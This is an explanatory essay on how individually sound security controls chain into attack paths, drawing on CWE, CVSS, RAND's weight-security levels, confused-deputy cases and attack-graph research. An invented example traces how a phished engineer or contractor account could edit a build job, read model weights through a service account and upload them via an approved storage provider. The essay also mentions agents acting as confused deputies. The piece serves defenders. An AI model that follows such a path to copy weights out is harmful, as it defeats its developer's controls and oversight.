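# Attack chaining across individually sound security controls

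## What an attack chain is, and what protecting model weights means

An attack chain, or attack path, is a sequence of steps through an organisation's computer systems in which each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. An intruder might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to log in to one machine, find on that machine a key to a second, and carry on until something valuable is within reach. No single step has to do much damage. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks*, wrote that attackers combine "seemingly inconsequential vulnerabilities" into damaging attacks, and that many necessary defences protect components only in isolation. (An attack graph is a map of all the attack paths through a system.)

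Defenders tend to buy, configure and inspect their safeguards one at a time. A system can therefore pass every inspection and still leave a path open from the outside to what it most needs to protect. For an AI developer, that is often the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

### Controls, weaknesses and chains

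A control is a safeguard with a stated job, such as a login check or a network filter. It is individually sound if it meets its own specification and would pass an inspection of it alone. For example, an access rule specified to admit only contractors who hold a valid security key is sound if it does exactly that. An inspector who only compares the rule with its specification will not ask whether the contractors needed access in the first place, because that is a question about the specification itself.

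The usual definition of a weakness comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its glossary defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. In an attack chain, an earlier step can create the circumstances that let a weakness contribute to a vulnerability. Attack chains also require a slightly wider definition of weakness than CWE's, one that includes a permission broader than its purpose needs, even when the code has no faults.

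Each step in a chain has a precondition, which is what the attacker must already have for the step to work, and a postcondition, which is what the attacker gains from it. Two steps join when the postcondition of one meets the precondition of the other.

A serious breach can happen without a chain. A single critical flaw can let a stranger take over a system in one step, and a specialist can find it by examining the flawed component without knowing anything about the rest of the network. A control can also be missing or incorrect. CWE uses "missing" for behaviour the developer never attempted and "incorrect" for behaviour the developer attempted but got wrong. A checklist should catch a missing control, and a test should catch an incorrect one. An individually sound control passes both checks. Real attacks often mix all of these. A path that runs only through sound controls is the extreme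 case, and the most awkward for an auditor because there is no defect to record.

The glossary's closest term for such a case is "reliance", a security-relevant assumption that a resource or behaviour has a given property. CWE's example is an access control that looks up a visitor's internet name to decide whether the visitor belongs to a trusted domain. Even if the check runs perfectly, it gives no protection when someone can forge the answer to the lookup.

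MITRE also distinguishes two ways in which weaknesses combine. CWE's *Chains and Composites* defines one of these, a chain, as a sequence in which one weakness, called "primary", directly creates the conditions for another, called "resultant". For example, the primary weakness might be an arithmetic error in which a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory, and the data it writes there spills into adjacent memory, which is the resultant weakness.

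A composite, by contrast, exists only when all its component weaknesses are present together. The standard example is symlink following, where a program opens what looks like its own file but is a link to a different one. The attack depends on several conditions, including a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing. A developer can keep a composite from becoming exploitable by removing any one component.

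Most of the catalogue's chains sit inside a single piece of software, but they show why chains are hard to see. CWE notes that one code scanner may report the primary part of a chain while another reports the resultant part elsewhere in the code, and that both reports would be correct. Similarly, if one team in an organisation manages laptops and another manages cloud permissions, each can describe its own part accurately without knowing the full path.

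An attack chain across an organisation has ordered steps, like a CWE chain, but a single step may require several conditions at once, like a composite. For example, a stolen password is useful only with a machine that accepts it. Removing any necessary condition stops that path, but the attacker may have another path that doesn't depend on that condition.

According to CWE's *Chain Elements*, "all weaknesses can be links in a chain," so defenders can't pick out the weaknesses that chain and fix only those. MITRE once kept a list of this kind but retired it for that reason.

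### Why severity scores rate one flaw at a time

Organisations cannot fix every vulnerability. Janse van Rensburg put the number reported to the US National Vulnerability Database in 2018 at more than 15,000, and pointed out that patches cause downtime and break other software. Security teams have to choose which vulnerabilities to fix, and a severity score is easy to sort by. The most familiar severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the system is for classifying and rating individual vulnerabilities.

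This is sensible because the base score covers only the intrinsic qualities of a flaw, which stay constant over time and across users' environments. A software maker can therefore publish one score for all its customers without knowing anything about their networks. A chain depends on which machines in a particular network can reach which others, and on who holds what permissions. Customers can adjust the score for their own environment and for current threats, but they have to do so themselves, since software makers and public databases typically supply only the base score. FIRST says explicitly that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

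Under the scoring rules, analysts should also count only a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. FIRST gives the example of a web server that can be made to reveal its administrator's password to anyone on the internet. The analyst records only a loss of confidentiality, because they don't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. This is reasonable for scoring one flaw, since the alternative is guesswork, but the score leaves out what the password opens, which an attacker would want to know next.

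FIRST does offer guidance on chaining, with a worked example:

- Vulnerability A does serious damage, but the attacker must already have a low-privileged account on the machine.
- Vulnerability B lets a remote attacker with no account run code there if a user is lured into a small interaction. By itself it does little harm.
- Exploiting B gives the attacker the local position that A requires. An analyst may then describe the chain from B to A with a combined rating, which takes B's ease of exploitation and A's impact.

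The combined rating describes an attack that is as easy to start as B and as harmful as A, which neither separate rating shows. The improvement is limited, because combining ratings is optional guidance rather than a formal metric, and the analyst must identify which vulnerabilities combine. The rating therefore records a chain that somebody has already found. Every link must also be a vulnerability, so a permission that works exactly as its owner intended has no score to combine.

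### Model weights and RAND's framework

Weights are an unusually concentrated target because they are the end product of the computing power, data and research that go into a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop various attackers from stealing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids nearly all of that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimates costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

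The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes a bulk copy easier to notice or slow down than the theft of a short document. Customers also expect the model to be available all the time, so a developer that sells access cannot simply keep the weights offline.

The RAND team compiled 38 attack vectors from the literature and interviews with 32 experts. An attack vector is a technique that moves an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from password guessing and out-of-date software to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover. The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends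 the framework from weights to research know-how and keeps the same attacker classes.

| Level | Attacker class it should stop | Rough upper scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
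| SL4 | Leading state-backed institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

More precisely, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker. For SL5, RAND said only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by that level's class of attacker, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The levels are cumulative, and higher levels rely more on defence in depth, which means using several layers of controls so that one failure does not cause a compromise. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

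RAND grouped criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in the SL3 class, though they have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Some of the defenses also overlap. Measures that limit what an insider can do also limit an outsider who has taken over an insider's device, and most controls can't distinguish such an outsider from the employee.

Nevo and colleagues wrote that in most cases vulnerability to just one of the 38 vectors can compromise an organisation's security. This is literally true in some cases, such as when a second, less protected copy of the weights lets an attacker avoid the defences around the first. But in the feasibility ratings, RAND counted a vector as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even as one part of a longer operation. A high rating therefore often means that one link in a chain is easy to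 obtain, and the attacker may still need several others. The 2026 report is more explicit, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe vectors as individual techniques and add that a real campaign will typically chain several of them.

The same applies to the levels. RAND first placed each security measure in the lowest level whose attacker class could carry out the vector that the measure addresses. The team then worked with experts to adjust the results for interactions between measures and for defence in depth. The 2024 report acknowledges that rating vectors in isolation leaves out attackers' ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together", and that this ability influenced the levels only indirectly, through the experts' judgement. That seems a fair way to write general guidance, since nobody can list the paths through a network they haven't seen. But a developer cannot tell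 from the levels alone whether its own combination of permissions leaves an attack path open. RAND did not offer them for that purpose, and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The attacker classes are also dated, because they measure capability by the people, time and money it required in 2024. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The budgets in the table are therefore better used to rank attackers than to estimate current costs.

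### An invented developer

A small invented example makes it easier to see how sound controls can combine. An AI developer keeps its model weights in a central store. It runs a build service, which assembles and tests software automatically by following written instructions called build jobs. The relevant facts are these:

- **E1.** An attacker can start from an engineer's laptop, after the engineer falls for a phishing message (a deceptive message that gets the recipient to hand over access).
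- **E2.** An attacker can instead start from a contractor's remote account. Either starting point is a foothold, the first access an attacker gains inside an organisation.
- The engineer and the contractor may both edit the automated build jobs.
- **S.** The build service runs those jobs under a service account, an identity that software uses in place of a person. This account may read the weight store, because evaluation jobs have to load a model in order to measure it.
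- **X.** The network blocks egress, the traffic that leaves it, except to one approved cloud storage provider. That provider accepts uploads to any customer's account.

The developer reviewed and approved each of these permissions. None is a software vulnerability, so CVSS does not score them, and each control works as specified. Together, the facts form a path from either foothold to a copy of the weights outside the company.

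## How weaknesses that pass inspection join into a path

Let K be the set of everything an attacker currently holds, such as passwords, open sessions and positions on the network. The attacker can take a step s when K contains its precondition, pre(s). Taking the step adds its postcondition, post(s), to K, which may then meet the precondition of a step that was unavailable before. The chain is complete once K contains the target.

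A control's specification usually covers only one of these steps. It defines which requests to accept and relies on other controls to prevent the wrong people from being able to make one. Those other controls have the same kind of specification.

### From a phished laptop to the weights

Starting from E1, the path through the invented developer has four steps.

The attacker first needs the engineer's access, and uses the phishing message to get the engineer's credentials. The login check has to admit anyone who presents them. Its designers assumed that only the engineer would have them, or that controls deeper in the network would contain the damage if someone else did.

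The attacker then uses the engineer's session to edit a build job. Only people on an approved list may edit build jobs, and the engineer is on it because engineers often change how their software is tested. Whoever approved the list probably thought of build jobs as instructions for testing software, which is reasonable as long as the account that runs the jobs can't reach anything valuable.

Next, the build service runs the edited job under S, and the job requests the weights from the store. Both controls work correctly here. The build service runs jobs that approved people have written, and the store releases weights to S. The store's owners granted this access for evaluation jobs, but the store gives the same access to every job that runs under S, so their decision assumed that only people entitled to the weights could choose what S does. The attacker's job now has a copy of the weights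 on a machine inside the network.

Finally, the job uploads the copy. The egress filter (X) has to block every destination except the approved storage provider, and the upload goes to an account that the attacker opened with that provider. The network team assumed that staff would upload only to the company's own account, or that a build machine would hold nothing worth stealing.

An attacker who starts from E2, the contractor's account, joins the same path at the build job. Neither the engineer nor the contractor needs permission to read the weights. An auditor who checks the store's access list will find that it is accurate and that S is on it for a documented reason, but anyone who can edit a build job can also read the weights.

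*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, separates requirements, which specify what a mechanism can do, from policy, which determines what behaviour counts as secure. It concludes that "the satisfaction of requirements alone does not result in a secure system". It also lists four criteria for a protective mechanism: nobody can bypass it, it always runs, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough to assess. The weight store's access check could meet all four and still release the weights to the attacker's job. Editing the job through the engineer's account does not violate the tampering criterion, because the criterion forbids unauthorised changes and the account was authorised to edit the job.

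### Where paths tend to join

Some joints recur because they come from ordinary and mostly sensible ways of running computer systems.

S is a credential with more access than most of its tasks need. Evaluation jobs have to read the weights and ordinary software tests don't, but all of them run under the same account. Excess access tends to build up because one shared account is easier to manage than twenty narrow ones. Also, a permission that is too narrow breaks something the same day, while one that is too broad causes no trouble until someone abuses it. An inspector can correctly confirm that S needs to read the weight store without noticing that most jobs using S don't need that access.

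People also inherit permissions through groups and roles, and one group can contain another. Suppose a company adds a contractor to a group that can view test dashboards. A year later, a manager puts that group inside another one that can download customer data. Someone approved each change for a reason, but nobody decided that the contractor should be able to download customer data. The right to edit a group's membership matters even more, because whoever holds it can often gain all the group's permissions, yet this right may look clerical on an access list.

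Sign-in systems let one service trust another. With single sign-on, one identity service confirms a user's identity to many others, so users need fewer passwords and the company can cut off a departing employee in one place. Each connected service has to accept a valid statement from the identity service, so its security depends on the easiest way to obtain one, which might be a call to the help desk about a lost phone. Similarly, when a user lets a calendar tool read their mailbox, the mail service gives the tool a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. Someone who steals the token from the tool's maker can often read the mailbox, however secure the mail service's own login is.

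Encrypting stored data mainly protects against someone who gets hold of the disks or raw files without passing the access check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) encrypts data as it writes it to disk and decrypts it on retrieval, so a caller who has authenticated and has permission can read an encrypted object just like an unencrypted one. With storage of this kind, the attacker's build job would receive readable weights. Customers can also manage their own encryption keys, and AWS advises them to restrict key permissions to the identities and services that must use the key. This would shut out accounts that can reach the files without needing to decrypt them, but not S, which has a legitimate need for the key.

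Attackers often move data out of the network through a service that the organisation has approved. A filter that works by destination can distinguish the storage provider from the rest of the internet, but it may not be able to distinguish one customer's account from another's. Encryption protects the company's own uploads, but it can also hide the account name from the filter. Code-hosting sites and messaging tools pose the same problem, since almost anyone can open an account. Blocking all these services would stop work that staff need to do.

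### The confused deputy

Weaknesses can also join when a privileged program acts for a less privileged caller. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

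The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler passed that name to the operating system. The operating system checked that the compiler had a licence to write there, found that it did, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could reject the billing file's name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until staff added the licence, and to discover the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

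Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. The compiler had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

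Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without the right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

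The invented build service is a confused deputy that gives its users more control than Tymshare's compiler did. The compiler ran its own code and took only a file name from the user, whereas the build service carries out the user's whole instructions with the authority of S. AI agents can end up in a similar position when they read a stranger's email and then act with their user's permissions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security software company, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". This is a vendor's forecast, but the mechanism is the one Hardy described.

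### When secure parts make an insecure whole

In 1987 the computer scientist Daryl McCullough pointed out the importance of what he called hook-up security, the property that connecting secure components always gives a secure whole. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that this would be convenient because different teams build different components, and each team could verify its own part and know that the complete system was secure. McCullough showed that several established definitions of security lack this property, including noninterference. Noninterference divides users into "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not, and requires that nothing the high users do affects what the low users see.

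*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, contains an example small enough to work through by hand. A device takes two secret bits, H1 and H2, and generates a random bit, R. It combines them using exclusive or (⊕), which gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ, and publishes the result:

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

The device also sends R out on a secret channel, H3. Because R is a fresh coin flip each time, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, and low users learn nothing from it. Now suppose that someone runs a wire from H3 back to H2. H2 is then equal to R, and since any bit combined with itself gives 0, the device publishes its secret input:

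L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1

The device is unchanged. The new wire connects a secret output to a secret input, so an inspector who checks only that secrets stay on secret channels would approve it.

Leaks between two components can be subtler. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) assigns probabilities to an example of McCullough's in which two systems process secret requests and pass them on. When a cancel command arrives, a system with no pending secret request may publicly report "nothing to cancel", but doesn't have to. Suppose an idle system makes this report half the time, and each system passes on every request before the command arrives. Each system alone then makes the report half the time, whatever the users sending secret requests do, so it reveals nothing.

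When the two systems are connected so that each one's secret output is the other's secret input, a secret request circulates between them and always keeps one of them busy. Without a secret request, both systems report "nothing to cancel" 25% of the time, but with one, they never both report it. A low user who sees both systems report it therefore knows there was no secret request. McLean calculated that a malicious program on the secret side could use this to send about 0.17 bits per symbol to a low user, assuming requests pass between the systems instantly.

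Anderson describes a version of this from military computing, called the cascade problem, that is closer to an organisation's network. Under US rules, a computer certified to grade B3 could generally handle information from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret. No single computer could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. But connecting one computer of each kind at the Secret level creates a system that spans the whole range, even though each computer stays within its limit.

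### Conditions under which security composes

Whether a security property survives when systems are connected depends largely on whether information can flow back to where it came from. McLean compared four security properties in two arrangements. When one system only fed another, the combined system kept any of the properties that both systems had. When the second system also fed the first, only two of the four were sure to survive, and whether the others did depended on the details of the systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference composes without feedback and provided a method for preserving it with feedback. But feedback is everywhere in real systems, as Anderson points out in his chapter.

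Some stricter properties also survive feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which requires that secret information not affect the system behaviour a low user sees. McLean proposed a simpler one, separability, which allows no interaction between high and low activity in either direction and so rules out some harmless and useful designs, such as a secret audit log of what low users do. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines a property that permits such a log and proves that this property still composes.

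Several programming tools enforce a security condition that lets secrets affect whether a public computation makes progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems that each meet this condition can be insecure when combined. Systems that meet a stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through progress, still meet it when combined.

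These results show that checking every component is not enough in general, even when the checks are mathematical proofs. They are about information leaking through idealised systems, so they don't indicate how often real controls combine badly.

Datta, Franklin and colleagues, in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, set out conditions that apply more directly to networks and permissions. Their method has three parts:

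- Prove "local" properties, each of which concerns the actions of a single component. These remain true whatever else is running.
- Identify the assumptions that link the local properties to the security of the whole system, and check that every interface an attacker can use preserves them.
- Derive the security of the whole system from the local properties and the assumptions together.

The invented developer's weight store releases weights only to S. This local property restricts the weights to entitled people only if no one else can control S. The interface for editing build jobs lets other people control S, and a check of the weight store alone would not cover that interface.

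Datta and colleagues used the method to find a real flaw of this type in trusted computing, a technology that lets a machine prove to a remote party what software it has loaded. Each program records, in a protected part of a special chip, a fingerprint of the next program it loads, and the chip signs the record. This is secure as long as software without a recorded fingerprint can't add to the record. The original hardware standard guaranteed that, but a later extension added an instruction that starts an unrecorded program with full access to the chip. Such a program could add fingerprints of software the machine had never loaded. As with Hardy's compiler, the recording protocol hadn't changed, but a new permission elsewhere had made it unsafe.

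When some permissions control others, a security argument has to cover how permissions change over time. In one of the paper's examples, only Alice and Bob have administrator rights, and the programs they run never grant those rights to anyone. Only someone who has the rights can grant them, so nobody else can be the first to get them, and Alice and Bob remain the only administrators. The proof covers any number of other users and programs, but it depends on Alice's and Bob's programs behaving as described, which may no longer be true if an attacker takes over Alice's account.

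The method also has practical limits. Automating it was still an open problem when Datta and colleagues wrote. A broken assumption is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the system might be secure for some other reason. Leaving out an interface is a more dangerous mistake, because the analyst can then prove that a system is secure when it isn't.

### Forbidden combinations in finance

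Financial auditors already look for harmful combinations of permissions, under the name of separation of duties. The usual example is a permission to add suppliers to a company's records and a permission to approve payments. The company needs both, and an employee may properly hold either, but an employee who holds both could invent a supplier and approve payments to it.

To find such cases, an auditor starts with a list of conflicting permissions and works out what each employee can do, including through permissions inherited from groups and roles. The strict version of the rule prevents anyone from holding two conflicting permissions. A looser version lets an employee hold both but not use them on the same transaction, which suits small teams where people cover for one another. If a company can't avoid a conflict, it may add another safeguard, such as having a manager review the payments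 afterwards.

This improves on inspecting permissions one at a time, but the ordinary check would probably miss the path to the weights. The conflict is between editing build jobs and reading the weight store, and no employee needs to hold both permissions. The engineer and the contractor have the first, and S has the second. To find the conflict, the auditor would have to count S's permissions as belonging to everyone who can give it instructions.

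Separation of duties also relies on the difficulty of getting two employees to conspire, but an outsider who has taken over both of their accounts doesn't need their cooperation. And someone has to list the conflicting permissions in advance, which is manageable for well-understood processes such as paying suppliers but much harder for a whole network. A thousand permissions make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three, and the path from the engineer's laptop to the copied weights uses more than three.

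## Attack graphs: building them and finding the paths

To build an attack graph, an analyst describes each kind of step once, by its precondition and postcondition, and a program works out which steps connect in a particular network. Nobody has to list the harmful combinations of permissions in advance. The program follows only the steps open to an attacker who already has the results of earlier ones, so it doesn't need to test every set of three permissions.

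It needs five kinds of information about the network:

- which machines can open connections to which others, according to the firewall and router settings
- the known flaws on each machine, which usually come from a vulnerability scanner (a program that probes machines and compares what it finds with a database of reported flaws)
- the permissions of each account and group
- the attacker's starting point
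- the target

It also needs a library of general rules about attacks, which can be the same for every network. One such rule is that someone who has a user's password can log in wherever that user can.

Attack paths depend on the connections between machines as much as on the flaws in them. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (Herttuainen, Kuikka and Kaski, 2025) gives a small demonstration in which an attacker can reach a goal through a service on either machine 2 or machine 3. If machine 1 can no longer reach machine 2, the first path disappears, although every flaw is still there.

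### The invented developer as a set of rules

The example of the invented developer from the earlier sections is small enough to work through by hand. E1 and E2 are the two footholds, S is the build service's permission to read the weight store, and X is the route out through the approved storage provider. In the rules below, an arrow means that the statement on its left becomes true once everything on its right is true.

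1. The attacker controls the engineer's account ← E1
2. The attacker controls the contractor's account ← E2
3. The attacker can write a build job ← the attacker controls the engineer's account, and the engineer may edit build jobs
4. The attacker can write a build job ← the attacker controls the contractor's account, and the contractor may edit build jobs
5. The attacker has the weights on a build machine ← the attacker can write a build job, and S
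6. The attacker has the weights outside the network ← the attacker has the weights on a build machine, and X

A program starts with the facts about the network and applies every rule it can, in rounds. In the first round, rules 1 and 2 give the attacker both accounts. Rules 3 and 4 then give control of a build job, rule 5 gives a copy of the weights inside the network, and rule 6 gives a copy outside it. A fifth round adds nothing new, so the program stops.

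The program draws the graph by working back from the target and recording what each fact depends on. The copy outside depends on the copy inside and on X. The copy inside depends on the build job and on S. The build job depends on either of two accounts, so the graph splits there into two branches that end at E1 and E2.

### Graphs of whole situations

The earliest automated designs used a different kind of graph, in which each node describes the attacker's whole situation. Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories proposed one in 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Their system takes as input attack templates that describe generic steps and their conditions, a configuration file that describes the network and its machines, and an attacker profile that lists the attacker's tools, skills and physical access. Each node records which machines the attacker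 has reached, with what level of access, and what the attacker has changed. Each edge is one action by the attacker or by someone the attacker has tricked.

The program can build the graph backwards from a goal. In one example, the goal is to use an ordinary account on machine M, and two templates end in that kind of access. The first is a remote login from a machine whose users M admits without a password, and machines A and B both qualify. The second requires physical access to M, which this attacker lacks. But the attacker has physical access to B and a disc that will start it. The program therefore finds a path in which the attacker restarts B from the disc, takes over an account there and logs in to M, which admits the user as its settings require.

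Each edge also carries an estimate of the attacker's cost, time or chance of success, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the easiest attack. Phillips and Swiler expected these estimates to be too rough for a single easiest path to mean much, so they proposed finding all the paths that are nearly as easy and looking for edges that many of them share. They also expected the graph to reveal high-risk paths "even if there are no vulnerabilities on individual portions of them".

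The drawback is that every additional fact about an attack can double the size of the graph, because n facts that can each be true or false have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The invented developer example has 13 possible situations, including the one in which the attacker has nothing yet. With 20 footholds instead of two, it would have 4,194,301, because the attacker might hold any combination of the 20 accounts. Phillips and Swiler acknowledged that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

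In 2002, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University addressed the problem with model checking, a technique engineers use to find bugs in circuits and protocols. A model checker takes a model of a system and a property that should always hold. If the property can fail, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in the failure. Sheyner's team stated properties such as "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine without setting off the alarm", so that each counterexample was a successful attack. They then modified the model checker to produce all the counterexamples together, as a graph. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), a report to the US Air Force, includes this work and a proof that the graph contains every attack the model allows and only situations from which the intruder can succeed.

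Their test network had two machines behind a firewall, and an alarm system that watched traffic between those machines and the outside world but not traffic between the two machines. One path in the graph starts with a break-in on the first machine, using a variant of the attack that the alarm system can't recognise. The intruder then attacks the second machine from the first. This second attack includes a remote login that would have set off the alarm if it had come from outside, but the alarm system worked as specified throughout.

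The model of this network had 91 true-or-false variables but only 101 reachable situations, and the program finished in about five seconds. The team then added two machines, four types of attack, several flaws and more flexible firewall settings. The larger model had 229 variables, and its attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Building the graph took two hours, but only five minutes of that was model checking. The slow part was the team's own code for generating the graph, which they were still working on.

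Better code would not have been enough, though. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five flaws each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Many of the paths differed only in the order of unrelated steps, but Ou and colleagues pointed out that the graph could still grow exponentially without these duplicates.

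### Graphs of single facts

In 2002 Paul Ammann and colleagues proposed avoiding the need to record whole situations by assuming monotonicity, which Janse van Rensburg quotes as "the precondition of an exploit, once satisfied, never becomes unsatisfied". This means attackers never lose anything they have gained, so the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter and the program only has to work out whether each fact can ever become true. The result is a dependency graph, like the one for the invented developer. With 20 footholds, that graph would contain 23 derived facts instead of more than four million situations.

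Wang, Singhal and Jajodia explain in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* that an attacker can take a step in a dependency graph only if all its preconditions hold, but a precondition holds if any one earlier step provides it. Their model includes ordinary services as well as flaws, since an attacker can use both. Defenders therefore can't remove every step in the graph without also removing services that people need.

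MulVAL, described in Ou's Princeton doctoral thesis (2005), applies this approach using Datalog, a language for logical rules. Under one of its rules, an attacker can run code on a machine with a service's permissions if three facts hold: the service runs on that machine, it has a flaw that can be exploited remotely to gain privileges, and the attacker can reach it over the network. Scanners supply the first two facts, and MulVAL derives the third from other rules.

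Ou and colleagues extended MulVAL to output complete graphs, and illustrated it with an attack on a workstation:

- The attacker takes over a public web server through a known flaw.
- The firewall allows the web server to contact a file server. The attacker can get into the file server through a flaw in its file-sharing software, or can simply change files on it if the sharing settings are too generous.
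- The workstation runs programs that it loads from the file server. The attacker replaces one of them and waits for somebody to open it.

The graph shows the sharing settings and the software flaw as alternative causes of the same result. Ou and colleagues say that their graphs show "why" an attack can happen, while Sheyner's show "how". A "why" graph grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ou and colleagues generated graphs for networks of 1,000 fully connected machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. The running time grew between the square and the cube of the number of machines.

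A compact graph can still contain too many paths to list. An earlier version of MulVAL printed each path separately, and its output became unmanageably large on a real network of just 20 machines.

Janse van Rensburg argued that monotonicity gets too much credit for these savings. In his counterexample, an attacker can break into any of n gateways and find a different credential on each. The target admits anyone who presents n − 1 of these credentials. The example is monotonic because the attacker never loses anything, yet a graph of whole situations still needs a node for every combination of compromised gateways, which is more than a million for n = 20. A dependency graph can cover the same case with 20 rules, one for each credential the attacker might lack. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from giving each fact its own node, which monotonicity makes safe.

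Some of the fastest methods also assume that each step requires only one thing the attacker has already gained. Janse van Rensburg checked this against 26 flaws in smart-home devices and could describe every one that way. The invented developer example also fits, since each of its rules requires one thing the attacker has gained and at most one fixed fact about the network. The assumption fails for a login that requires both a password and a phone, because an attacker must steal both. A graph built on it would have to leave out one of the two, even though the login's security comes from requiring both.

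### When attackers lose access

Monotonicity is often false in detail. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, models an attack on a remote-login service that gives the attacker control of the machine but stops the service, so any later step that needed the service would fail. Phillips and Swiler give an example in which the attacker crashes one machine to take over its connection to another, and so can't use the first machine until it restarts. Attackers also lose access when passwords change, sessions expire, or a security team notices them and shuts them out.

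*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* says that methods relying on monotonicity cannot represent real-world situations, and it offers a technique that is more expressive than those methods and faster than model checking. Ou and colleagues were less concerned about monotonicity, arguing that nearly every attack has its root cause in the network's configuration, which still permits the attack even if some details of the attack are not monotonic.

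Monotonicity assumes that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. For defenders, the resulting error is at least in the safer direction. The graph may include paths that nobody could complete, but the assumption doesn't remove any real ones. A set of fixes that blocks every path in the graph therefore also blocks every real path that the rules and data cover. However, defenders may spend money on blocking impossible attacks. The graph also can't answer questions about timing, such as whether a security team could remove an intruder before the next step.

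### Which fixes block every path

The rules for the invented developer reduce to one expression. The attacker gets the weights out if

(E1 or E2) and S and X

are all true. This gives two paths, one that needs E1, S and X, and one that needs E2, S and X. The permissions to edit build jobs are also preconditions, but suppose that the developer can't withdraw them without stopping people's work. That leaves four facts that it could change.

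| Facts the developer removes | What remains | Can the attacker still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | E2, S, X | Yes, through the contractor |
| E2 | E1, S, X | Yes, through the engineer |
| S | E1, E2, X | No |
| X | E1, E2, S | No |
| E1 and E2 | S, X | No |

The minimal sets of fixes are therefore {S}, {X} and {E1, E2}; leaving out any member of a set would reopen a path. Any other set that blocks every known path contains one of these. S and X are choke points, steps that every known path to the target crosses.

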